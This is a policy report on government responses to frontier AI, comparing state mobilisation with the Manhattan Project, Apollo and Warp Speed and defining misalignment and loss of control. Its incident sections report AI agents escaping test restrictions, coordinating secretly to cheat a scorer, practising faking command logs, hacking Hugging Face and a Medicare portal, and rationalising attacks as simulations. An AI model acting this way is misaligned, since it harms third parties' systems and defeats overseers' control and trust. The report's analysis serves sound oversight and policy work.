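# How governments respond to frontier AI: priority, mobilisation and attention to misalignment

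## What governments are responding to, and how to judge a response

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those being trained to surpass them. A general-purpose system can write, program, analyse data and operate a computer, whereas older AI software did one job. Private companies, usually called frontier developers, build these systems. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and several others in China, which trail the American leaders. Governments are therefore responding to technology that companies develop on their own schedule.

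Governments have reason to care about frontier AI because the most capable systems may strengthen a country's economy and military, and may also cause serious harm. That harm could come from hostile actors using the systems or from the systems' own behaviour, and public debate often conflates the two.

Much of the worry concerns agents, which are AI models that can use software tools to run programs, visit websites and send messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how developers went in five years from programs that produced text to agents able to complete tasks that would take a person hours, days or even weeks.

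Hacking tests give some of the clearer figures on what AI models can do, because a break-in either works or fails. When Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025, it used a set of 40 exercises. By 2026 it was also testing whether models could find previously unknown software flaws, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In ExploitGym, a very difficult set of 898 tasks, a model has to break into a program and bring back a hidden string of characters. By July 2026 OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once on 700 of them. That same month, a group of agents pooling their work found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. These figures are a poor guide to how a system would do in an office, but they measure the skill that determines whether an agent stays where its developers put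 it.

Developers also use AI systems for part of the research that produces the next ones. If AI came to do that research itself, each generation of systems might speed up the development of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has warned that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's means of controlling them.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

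Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. It does not require malice, and it arises easily from the way developers train models. Software scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wanted, so training can strengthen the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. It also describes a newer case, in which OpenAI gave an agent the task of recreating a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward.

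Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The clearest example is still a forecast, which Amodei made in a September 2026 essay. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he imagined a swarm of agents taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines that survives attempts to clear it. He thought agents might be capable of this within 6 to 12 months.

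Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, so the intent is theirs. For example, US security companies say that the Kimi models made by Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, can be tricked into providing recipes for biological weapons, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

A government can work hard on misuse without addressing misalignment. Rules against misuse require developers to refuse dangerous requests, check who is asking and reserve the strongest hacking functions for vetted users, and they punish offenders. These measures take effect when someone outside the company asks for something. In the 2026 incidents, the agents ran inside OpenAI and Anthropic, or on a testing partner's systems, and their tasks came from the companies themselves, not from outside users. For the hacking tests, the companies had deliberately left off the safeguards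 that apply to customers, to measure what the models could do. A rule that keeps a dangerous model from the public doesn't govern what the model does before anyone outside the company can use it.

Misuse and misalignment share some remedies. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. OpenAI re-ran the July test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Tools built against misuse can therefore restrain a misaligned agent if the company runs them on its own work, but a rule written for customers does not require that. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that agents can do unintended things, as his company's had, and that other people might have them do the same things on purpose.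 He advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which would help in either case.

### Agents on other people's systems in 2026

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its model GPT‑5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that it never planned to release. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. They got round both restrictions by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. The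 most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The break-in did not improve their scores, and OpenAI later found that its scorer never made the check that worried the agents.

Some experts object to calling this behaviour "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says the system did what its makers asked but cheated in doing so. On PBS, a researcher from the AI Now Institute called "gone rogue" the wrong story because OpenAI had built agents to attack systems and then set them an impossible task. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly not an allowed way to complete the task.

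Hobbhahn's argument is stronger. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent remarked that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and other agents refused to take part. A system that merely followed its instructions would not produce that split. But the sceptics are right that the setting was unusual. OpenAI had removed safeguards and set tasks that none of its models had solved before, and the hundredfold drop suggests that the same models behave very differently under ordinary conditions.

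The events of July are strong evidence of misalignment but mixed evidence of loss of control. The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, and an alert did not expose them until 19 July, by which time they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not grasp what it meant. During those weeks, people were not controlling the agents in any useful sense. Once staff understood, however, they stopped the runs and locked down the model. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though some did practise faking the record of their own commands. That finding is limited because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging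 Face* (2026) also notes, and the agreement excluded the quality of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own inquiry.

The Australian case did less damage but is in one respect more troubling, because nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. An OpenAI agent had been assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what came next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. OpenAI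 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without the email.

The agent's developer took almost eight weeks to record the intrusion into a government system and twelve to report it. The case does not show an agent resisting correction, since nobody tried to correct it. Control depends on somebody noticing a problem, and for most of the summer nobody in Canberra was in a position to notice this one.

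Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI's first public statement. In 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden item. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The models used basic techniques. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

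Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and says that no model pursued a goal of its own. That seems fair for much of what happened, because the models could reach real systems and had been misinformed about their situation. It fits Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, less well, because in all four of its runs it recognised in its reasoning that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic concedes that six runs are too few to show that newer models behave better, and it is judging its own models when it says that their alignment was mostly sound. None of the models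 tried to escape its test environment, so the case provides little evidence about whether people could contain one that did.

OpenAI has told over 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company disclosed four more in October, including two that it had flagged as critical and had taken months to find. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 cases of agents acting out of bounds, and that OpenAI disputes the claims. Chinese companies have disclosed far less, but Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" by agents after outside researchers spotted them seeking information from a map app. The number of known incidents is a poor guide to whether they are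 becoming more common, because it rises when companies search harder, and OpenAI is going through records back to November 2025.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI wrote that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question until this year. That changed when misalignment affected other people's computers, which also made it a matter for police, courts and ministers.

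### One event, several verdicts

Whether officials conclude that control was lost depends on the definition they use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which would include the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic cases. None of the three qualifies under the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A United Nations scientific panel refers to people being unable to "reliably" direct, constrain or stop a system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The July incidents could meet that definition or not, depending on how "reliably" is read. In the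 same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has no doubt that significant loss-of-control events are already happening.

Stix and colleagues propose grades instead of a yes or no:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: harm of the greatest severity, and permanent, such as human extinction.

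The 2026 cases look like deviations, the mildest of the three grades. The Institute for Security and Technology uses a different scale, from 0 to 5. Its features of level 4 include several warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and widespread incidents in systems already in use. The July attack shows only some of these, so it reaches level 4 only if one or two are enough. A minister could truthfully be told that the attack was in the mildest grade on one scale or arguably one step from the top on the other, so neither description is much use without the facts behind it.

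Officials can also wrongly suspect AI of causing an incident. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's belief that "SI" might be responsible. SI stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's term since September for AI in general. The term does not imply that superhuman AI exists. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem. Such alarm shows that officials are paying attention to AI, but not that their government understands misalignment.

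### What to ask of a government, and what to count

In this report, AI counts as a national priority if the head of government takes it up personally and it receives money, staff or legal authority ahead of competing demands, so speeches alone are not enough.

A government's response amounts to mobilisation if the state directs a large share of national resources to one goal, under central direction and with power to compel. The benchmarks are programmes such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each was a crash programme, a state-funded project with one technical goal, a deadline and priority access to scarce resources. In soft nationalisation, a government instead gradually gains influence over private AI companies through contracts, reviews, shareholdings or threats, without taking them over. It can gain a lot of influence this way without mobilising.

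The high priority a government gives AI doesn't show how much attention it pays to misalignment. A government may want frontier AI badly and consider only the danger that enemies and criminals might misuse it.

Governments can easily make statements on all of these points, but four signs help to separate commitment from talk. Money is the easiest sign to find and the easiest to misread. Governments announce more than they spend, and they like to count private investment as their own achievement. Spending on data centres shows that a state wants AI, but not whether it fears losing control of it. Spending on protection has at least one useful benchmark. OpenAI says that it spends more than $500,000 a day on searching its own records for misaligned conduct, which would exceed $180 million over a year. That figure can be compared with the budget of any public body that claims to watch for the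 same thing.

Legal authority means the power to demand information, inspect, delay a release or order a shutdown, with a penalty for refusal. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email sent by OpenAI. Its government has since set up a taskforce, is considering a duty to report such incidents, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The duty and the legislation count for little until they exist. Using an existing power also counts, so California's lawsuit matters whatever the court decides.

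Expert staff are the people who can read an agent's records and tell a misaligned system from an ordinary software fault. Many work in an AI security institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. The number of expert staff matters, and so does whether they are consulted. Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, but when the Medicare email arrived, cybersecurity staff handled it as a website vulnerability and rated its impact low. The institute heard about it nine days later, after a minister's office pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told.

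A government's concern for safety is hardest to fake when it gives up something it wanted for safety's sake. Money, laws and staff are weaker evidence because they can serve a race to build AI just as well. Companies have given some examples of such sacrifices. After July OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. A state could similarly slow its programme, delay a model or accept a rival drawing closer. Donald Trump told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but would not put the United States in "a deep second position", which at least identifies something he would not accept for safety. Xi Jinping said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control", but did not say what China would or would not give up to keep it so.

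## How states have mobilised for a technology before

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon, are the usual benchmarks for an all-out state effort to develop a technology. China's equivalent is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that made the country a nuclear and space power between 1955 and 1970. Operation Warp Speed, the American push for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, is the most recent case and worked quite differently. All four reached their goals, so they alone can't show what separates success from failure. The table therefore also includes Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state attempt in the 1980s to build computers that could reason, which missed its aims. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

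| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Two Bombs, One Satellite | Operation Warp Speed | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb in time for use in the war | Astronauts on the Moon and safely back by the end of 1969 | Nuclear bombs, missiles to carry them, and a satellite | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | Computers that reason and understand language, within ten years |
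| In charge | US Army, under General Leslie Groves | NASA | From 1962, a Communist Party commission under Zhou Enlai | US health and defence secretaries | A research institute set up by the trade ministry |
| Cost | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion | About 10.7 billion yuan for the atomic bomb alone | At least $29.8 billion committed | About ¥55 billion |
| Peak share of national output | 0.4% | 0.4% | Unknown; very roughly 1% a year on average for the atomic bomb | Under 0.1% | About 0.002% |
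| Workforce | 125,000 to 130,000 | About 410,000 | No reliable total | Hundreds of officials, plus the companies' own staff | About 100 at the institute |
| Powers over firms | Wartime priorities, land seizure, secrecy | Contracts and the top priority rating | The state owned the factories | Contracts with priority ratings | Almost none |
| Duration | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1955–70 | May 2020 to December 2021 | 1982–92 |
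| Result | Bombs tested and used in 1945 | First landing in July 1969 | Atomic bomb 1964, hydrogen bomb 1967, satellite 1970 | Two vaccines in December 2020; dose target met late | Working machines that few people wanted |

### The Manhattan Project

Franklin Roosevelt first heard the case for atomic research in October 1939, when an adviser brought him a letter from Albert Einstein, and he responded by setting up a committee. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, finds that no single decision created the bomb project. Roosevelt committed the country in steps over three years, ending in December 1942, when he approved full-scale factories. The refugee physicists behind Einstein's letter had wrongly read the delay before that meeting as a sign that he did not take the threat seriously. Their mistake is a reason for caution about judging any government by its first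 response.

Groves took command in September 1942. Within two days he obtained a factory site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated to buy, and a better priority rating, which determined whose orders suppliers filled first. Groves later said he got the rating by threatening to tell the president that the project had to stop because the War Production Board would not cooperate.

Nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so Groves pushed three of them to full scale at once. Because he skipped the pilot plants where engineers would normally find faults, they found them in the factories. The first production line for separating uranium with magnets leaked and short-circuited, and Groves had to shut it down within weeks. Copper for the magnets was scarce, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

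The project's Tennessee works had a peak demand of around 300 megawatts, or roughly 1% of the national total. Gosling gives the famous but mistaken figure of one-seventh of all the power produced in the United States by the end of the war, which makes the comparison with AI's demand for electricity misleading. That share would have averaged more than 3,000 megawatts, beyond the entire capacity of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public utility that supplied the site.

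Congress funded the Manhattan Project with little scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the first estimate was about $148 million, a fifteenth of the final cost. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque without knowing what it was for.

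Groves also relied on persuasion. The chemical company DuPont thought plutonium was unlikely to be mass-produced by 1945, but he won it over by appealing to its patriotism. DuPont took the work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to the US Energy Department's web history *Manhattan Project*. Only a couple of thousand of them were at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Most of the rest built and ran the factories that made the bomb material.

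The Manhattan Project accounted for about 0.6% of war spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on the project up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, against about $3.3 trillion for the whole war.

### Apollo

In 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space, Congress decided to pay for a Moon landing. John F. Kennedy set the end of the decade as the deadline. NASA planned and managed the work but contracted most of it out. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that between 80% and 90% of the agency's budget went on contracts. The number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew to 36,000. Together they made up more than one in every 200 employed Americans.

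In April 1962 Kennedy assigned Apollo the highest national priority in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 144* (1962), held by the National Archives. The earlier Mercury programme, which sent the first Americans into space, had shown why NASA wanted this rating. Mercury had money and political support but still had to wait behind missile programmes. *Brickbat Priority*, a chapter of NASA's history of Mercury, describes how the agency had to argue for the top rating. Without it, approval for heavy overtime and preferential access to scarce materials was delayed until well into 1959.

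Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on what they include. The Congressional Research Service uses a NASA-published total of $19.4 billion. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* gives $25.8 billion, made up of $20.6 billion in direct costs plus buildings, salaries and overheads, or $28.0 billion with the robotic Moon probes and the Gemini flights that prepared for Apollo. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year, 1966. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4% for NASA as a whole, and people often quote this larger figure as Apollo's.

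### Two Bombs, One Satellite

The Chinese word *dan* covers both bombs and missiles, so the "two bombs" of the name are a nuclear weapon and the missile that delivers it. Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided on a nuclear programme in January 1955 and at first relied on Soviet help. The Soviet Union refused to supply a sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. China was then in a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and its leaders argued over whether to continue the programme before deciding to do so.

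Nobody had clear authority over China's nuclear bomb programme until November 1962, when the party set up a commission led by the premier, Zhou Enlai, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. It adopted a plan to test a bomb by 1964, or early 1965 at the latest. The commission could assign scientists, factories and railway wagons because the state already controlled them all. According to official Chinese accounts, more than 900 factories, research institutes and colleges took part. China tested the bomb in October 1964, on schedule.

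John Lewis and Xue Litai, in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), estimated that China's atomic bomb cost 10.7 billion yuan from 1955 to 1964. That averages about 1% of Chinese output a year, more than double the share of US output spent on Apollo in its peak year. The calculation is rough because Chinese statistics from the period are poor, and it excludes the hydrogen bomb, most missile work and the satellite. Even so, China, then a very poor country, evidently spent a larger share of its income on the bomb than the United States spent on either of its own crash programmes.

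### Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed left research and manufacturing to private companies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditor, describes how the government backed six vaccines that used different ways of provoking an immune response. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still running, and the government bore much of the financial risk of a vaccine failing and its doses being wasted. Groves had made the same kind of bet with his three methods. By October 2021 the United States had ordered 1.7 billion doses, 500 million of them from three companies whose vaccines American regulators had not cleared, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

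Officials used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other business. They gave priority ratings to all six vaccine contracts and, by December 2020, to 18 supply contracts. The government also sent the Army Corps of Engineers to oversee factory expansions, sped up visas for technicians and requested 16 military staff as temporary quality controllers.

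The first two vaccines won emergency authorisation in December 2020, on schedule, but the doses came more slowly. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021, far short of the target of 300 million, though by September the government had acquired over 673 million. Bown (2022) credits much of this output to the priority-rated contracts, which put the US government's orders first by making other buyers wait. He also examines whether US policymakers should have changed the contracts in early 2021 to help meet demand abroad.

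Warp Speed cost slightly more than Apollo in nominal terms, but far less after adjusting for inflation. It also took a much smaller share of the economy than either earlier American programme. The government had committed $13 billion by the end of 2020 and $29.8 billion by the following September, so each year's commitments were under 0.1% of output.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to overtake American computing within ten years. It planned to do this by building machines that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo and staffed it with researchers on loan from the country's big electronics companies. The institute built the computers it had specified, in which hundreds of processors worked through logical rules at the same time. In 1992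 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, but there was little demand for it.

The project failed mainly because it committed to a specific method but described the intended result only vaguely. Its founders bet that intelligence would come from logical rules and from special hardware to run them quickly. During the 1980s, ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same work for less, and researchers lost interest in rule-based systems. The companies had lent staff but were reluctant to invest their own money because they saw no product to sell. The institute met its technical targets, but these did not show whether it was getting closer to a machine that could hold a conversation.

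The Japanese programme was small, but its main problem was that it was building the wrong machine, which a larger budget would not have changed. It spent about ¥5 billion a year, or around 0.002% of Japanese output. Apollo's peak share of US output was some two hundred times larger.

### A five-part test

American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis is a useful comparison because it was well funded. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war", and the Congressional Research Service finds that it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo's $98 billion.

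But annual funding never exceeded 0.1% of economic output, and it served aims that could conflict: varied energy sources, commercial success and a cleaner environment. Funding rose quickly, then fell once oil became cheap.

Set beside the other cases, this suggests five things to look for.

- **Share of output.** The state spends, or directs others to spend, something near 0.4% of national output in the peak year. Below 0.1% the programme fails this part.
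- **One goal with a deadline.** An outsider could tell whether the programme had succeeded, and by when it should have. On paper NASA listed five goals for Apollo, but everyone knew which one counted.
- **Central direction.** One office can settle disputes and commit money. The American bomb project lacked this until Groves arrived, and the Chinese one until 1962.
- **Power to compel.** The state can make companies or people do what they would otherwise refuse, and does so when it needs to.
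- **First call on scarce inputs.** The programme gets materials, power and skilled people ahead of other users, as Mercury at first did not.

| | Share of output | One goal, deadline | Central direction | Power to compel | First call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Two Bombs, One Satellite | Probably | Yes, for the atomic bomb | From 1962 | Yes | Yes |
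| Operation Warp Speed | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US energy research | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Apollo and Warp Speed score "partly" on compulsion because their priority ratings could move their orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, but the main contractors took part willingly. The test measures mobilisation and does not predict success: Warp Speed fails the first part but still delivered vaccines. For AI, the test excludes money that companies choose to spend, however large the amount.

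### The American shares in 2026 dollars

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of US output in their peak years. The same share of US output in 2026, which is about $32 trillion, would be $128 billion. Because 0.4% is rounded, the true equivalent could be anywhere from about $112 billion to $144 billion.

Whole programmes can be scaled by share of output in the same way. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, equal to about 1% of US output in 1945, and the same share now would be about $320 billion. Dreier calculates that Apollo's share of the economy would have been $641 billion in 2019, or 3% of that year's output. In 2026 it would be about $960 billion.

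Adjusting only for prices gives far smaller numbers. The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, perhaps $34 billion today. That is roughly what the same purchases might cost now. Share of output is a better measure of priority because it shows how much the country gave up at the time.

The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak spending to 1946, after the war, and puts it at 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of output. Together, those shares imply that federal spending was about 40% of output. That fits fiscal 1945 but not fiscal 1946, when federal spending had fallen to about a quarter of output, so the peak year was probably 1945. The change of year doesn't affect the equivalent in 2026 dollars.

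### How the programmes handled their own dangers

In autumn 1942 the scientists overseeing the bomb project learned that Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, was building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground in the middle of the city. He had not told them or Groves. Gosling reports that Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the reaction would not get out of control. They were right, but all of them worked for the project. The day before the reactor first ran, Groves ordered DuPont to start work on the plutonium plant.

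That summer the physicist Edward Teller had raised a larger fear, that an atomic bomb might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to ignite the surrounding air and burn off the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it could not, and theorists at Los Alamos returned to the question. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

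The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, the hot region cools and the reaction cannot spread. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than was likely, and losses still exceeded gains. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce. They asked for further work because experiments had not yet confirmed parts of the argument.

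The nitrogen calculation is the most reassuring episode in the project's history, because the scientists took a remote but total danger seriously and had a physical theory with which to check it. But their report appeared a year after the first explosion, and no one outside the project had a say. In 1954, physicists at the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had treated one form of lithium as inert, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. There is no comparable calculation for misalignment, because no accepted theory predicts how a new AI system will behave.

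The Franck Report dealt with the consequences of using the atomic bomb, not with accidents. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first to international observers in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race that secrecy could not prevent. A panel of four senior project scientists answered that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The government used the bomb in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

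By then the original reason for haste, to build a bomb before Germany did, had gone. An Allied intelligence mission had established in 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos on those grounds.

The Apollo programme paused after a fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967 killed three astronauts in their capsule, which NASA had filled with pure oxygen and fitted with a hatch that opened inwards. NASA investigated its own failure, and Congress held hearings and created a safety panel to advise the agency. Crewed Apollo flights did not begin until October 1968, after engineers had redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin air used on the launch pad. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline. Near misses have seldom had the same effect as this fire, where the deaths were public,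 their cause was clear and engineers could test each remedy.

Warp Speed accelerated vaccine development and kept an outside check on it. Companies overlapped the stages of testing, but GAO found that all of them gathered early safety data before starting large trials. The drug regulator belonged to one of the departments running the programme, but it could refuse to authorise a vaccine. It authorised the first two after researchers had followed trial participants for about two months.

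The US Atomic Energy Commission shows what can happen when one body both promotes a technology and regulates it. Congress created it in 1946 to run military and civilian nuclear work. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission both to encourage the industry and to license its reactors. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers reported that they lacked the evidence to call a planned reactor near Detroit safe. The commission issued the construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advice from the public. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though without a serious release of radiation.

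In hearings in 1972 and 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission's own researchers said they doubted its rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency. Critics had complained for years about the conflict of interest between these roles, but the Congressional Research Service describes the reorganisation as a response to the energy crisis, so the conflict alone may not have been enough to cause the split.

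### Where the comparison with AI fails

Companies did most of the work on the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but the state chose the design, set the timetable and owned the product. Frontier AI differs because private companies own it. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, makes this point in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) and adds that the leading researchers work for a handful of commercial laboratories. He cites a forecasting workshop with eleven participants, many of whom doubted that the federal government could manage AI development directly. He prefers the Operation Warp Speed model, in which the state sets targets, coordinates computing power and provides security.

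Warp Speed is indeed the closer precedent, because it also worked through private companies with products of their own. Laye is much less convincing when he says he is certain that such an effort would, within a year, produce an AI able to do ten years of AI research in one year. Warp Speed had trials that could show whether a vaccine worked, but there is no equivalent test for whether an AI can speed up research that much.

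The government was the only customer for an atomic bomb or a lunar module, so public spending measured nearly the whole effort and stopped when the government lost interest. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, so a country can put enormous resources into AI while its government spends little, and the government cannot end the effort by cutting a budget. In this respect AI is closer to energy research, which also depended on private buyers, although AI has found its buyers much faster.

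AI also has no agreed end point. When the United States landed people on the Moon, anyone with a television could see that it had reached its goal. Companies and officials talk of reaching "artificial general intelligence", but they define it in different ways, and a system that met one definition would soon have a successor. The Fifth Generation project ran into trouble partly because its goal, "computers that reason", was similarly ill-defined. Washington's nearest equivalent today, the Genesis Mission for AI in science, began with 26 goals. IFP, an American think tank, contrasts this with the Manhattan Project's single goal. Without an agreed end point, whoever is leading in AI also has no natural moment to stop and deal with the dangers.

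The last difference is that software can be copied. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were making uranium and plutonium, and a spy who stole the bomb's design still had to make them. The Soviet Union had good spies and still took four years longer to build a bomb. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and a thief who copies it has the finished product without paying for the training. Anyone can download a model that its developer publishes openly. Running a large model for many users still takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments can use chips for some of the control that uranium once gave them. That control is weaker because ordinary businesses use the same chips and because a copy that has already spread cannot be recalled.

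## How frontier AI became a top priority in Washington

In January 2025 the US government was dismantling the few rules it had for frontier AI. By October 2026 it had a frontier AI task force that reported directly to the president. Rivalry with China was a constant theme, but for most of that time the administration used it as a reason to regulate less. In spring 2026 an AI model that was unusually good at hacking alarmed officials, and AI agents later broke into other people's systems. These events pushed policy toward more regulation. Fear of losing control of AI had little visible effect until autumn 2026.

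| Date | Step | Main causes | Part played by loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump cancels Biden's safety order | Opposition to regulation | None |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Rivalry with China, company lobbying | Slight |
| Spring 2026 | White House asks Anthropic to limit access to Mythos | A jump in hacking ability | None visible |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on cyber defence and model reviews | The same jump | None visible |
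| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Incidents, insiders' warnings, probably voters | Large |
| 29 September 2026 | Renaming order | Trump's own preference | None |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Rivalry with China, incidents, probably voters | Moderate |
| 13 October 2026 | Justice Department task force | Misuse, rivalry with China | None visible |

The last two columns are judgements based on what officials wrote and did. Their private reasons may have been different.

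### From safety rules to an AI race

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of such models gave three examples of serious danger: help with making weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, and an ability to evade human control through deception. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, which removed a rule that had treated loss of control as a danger in its own right. In a 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

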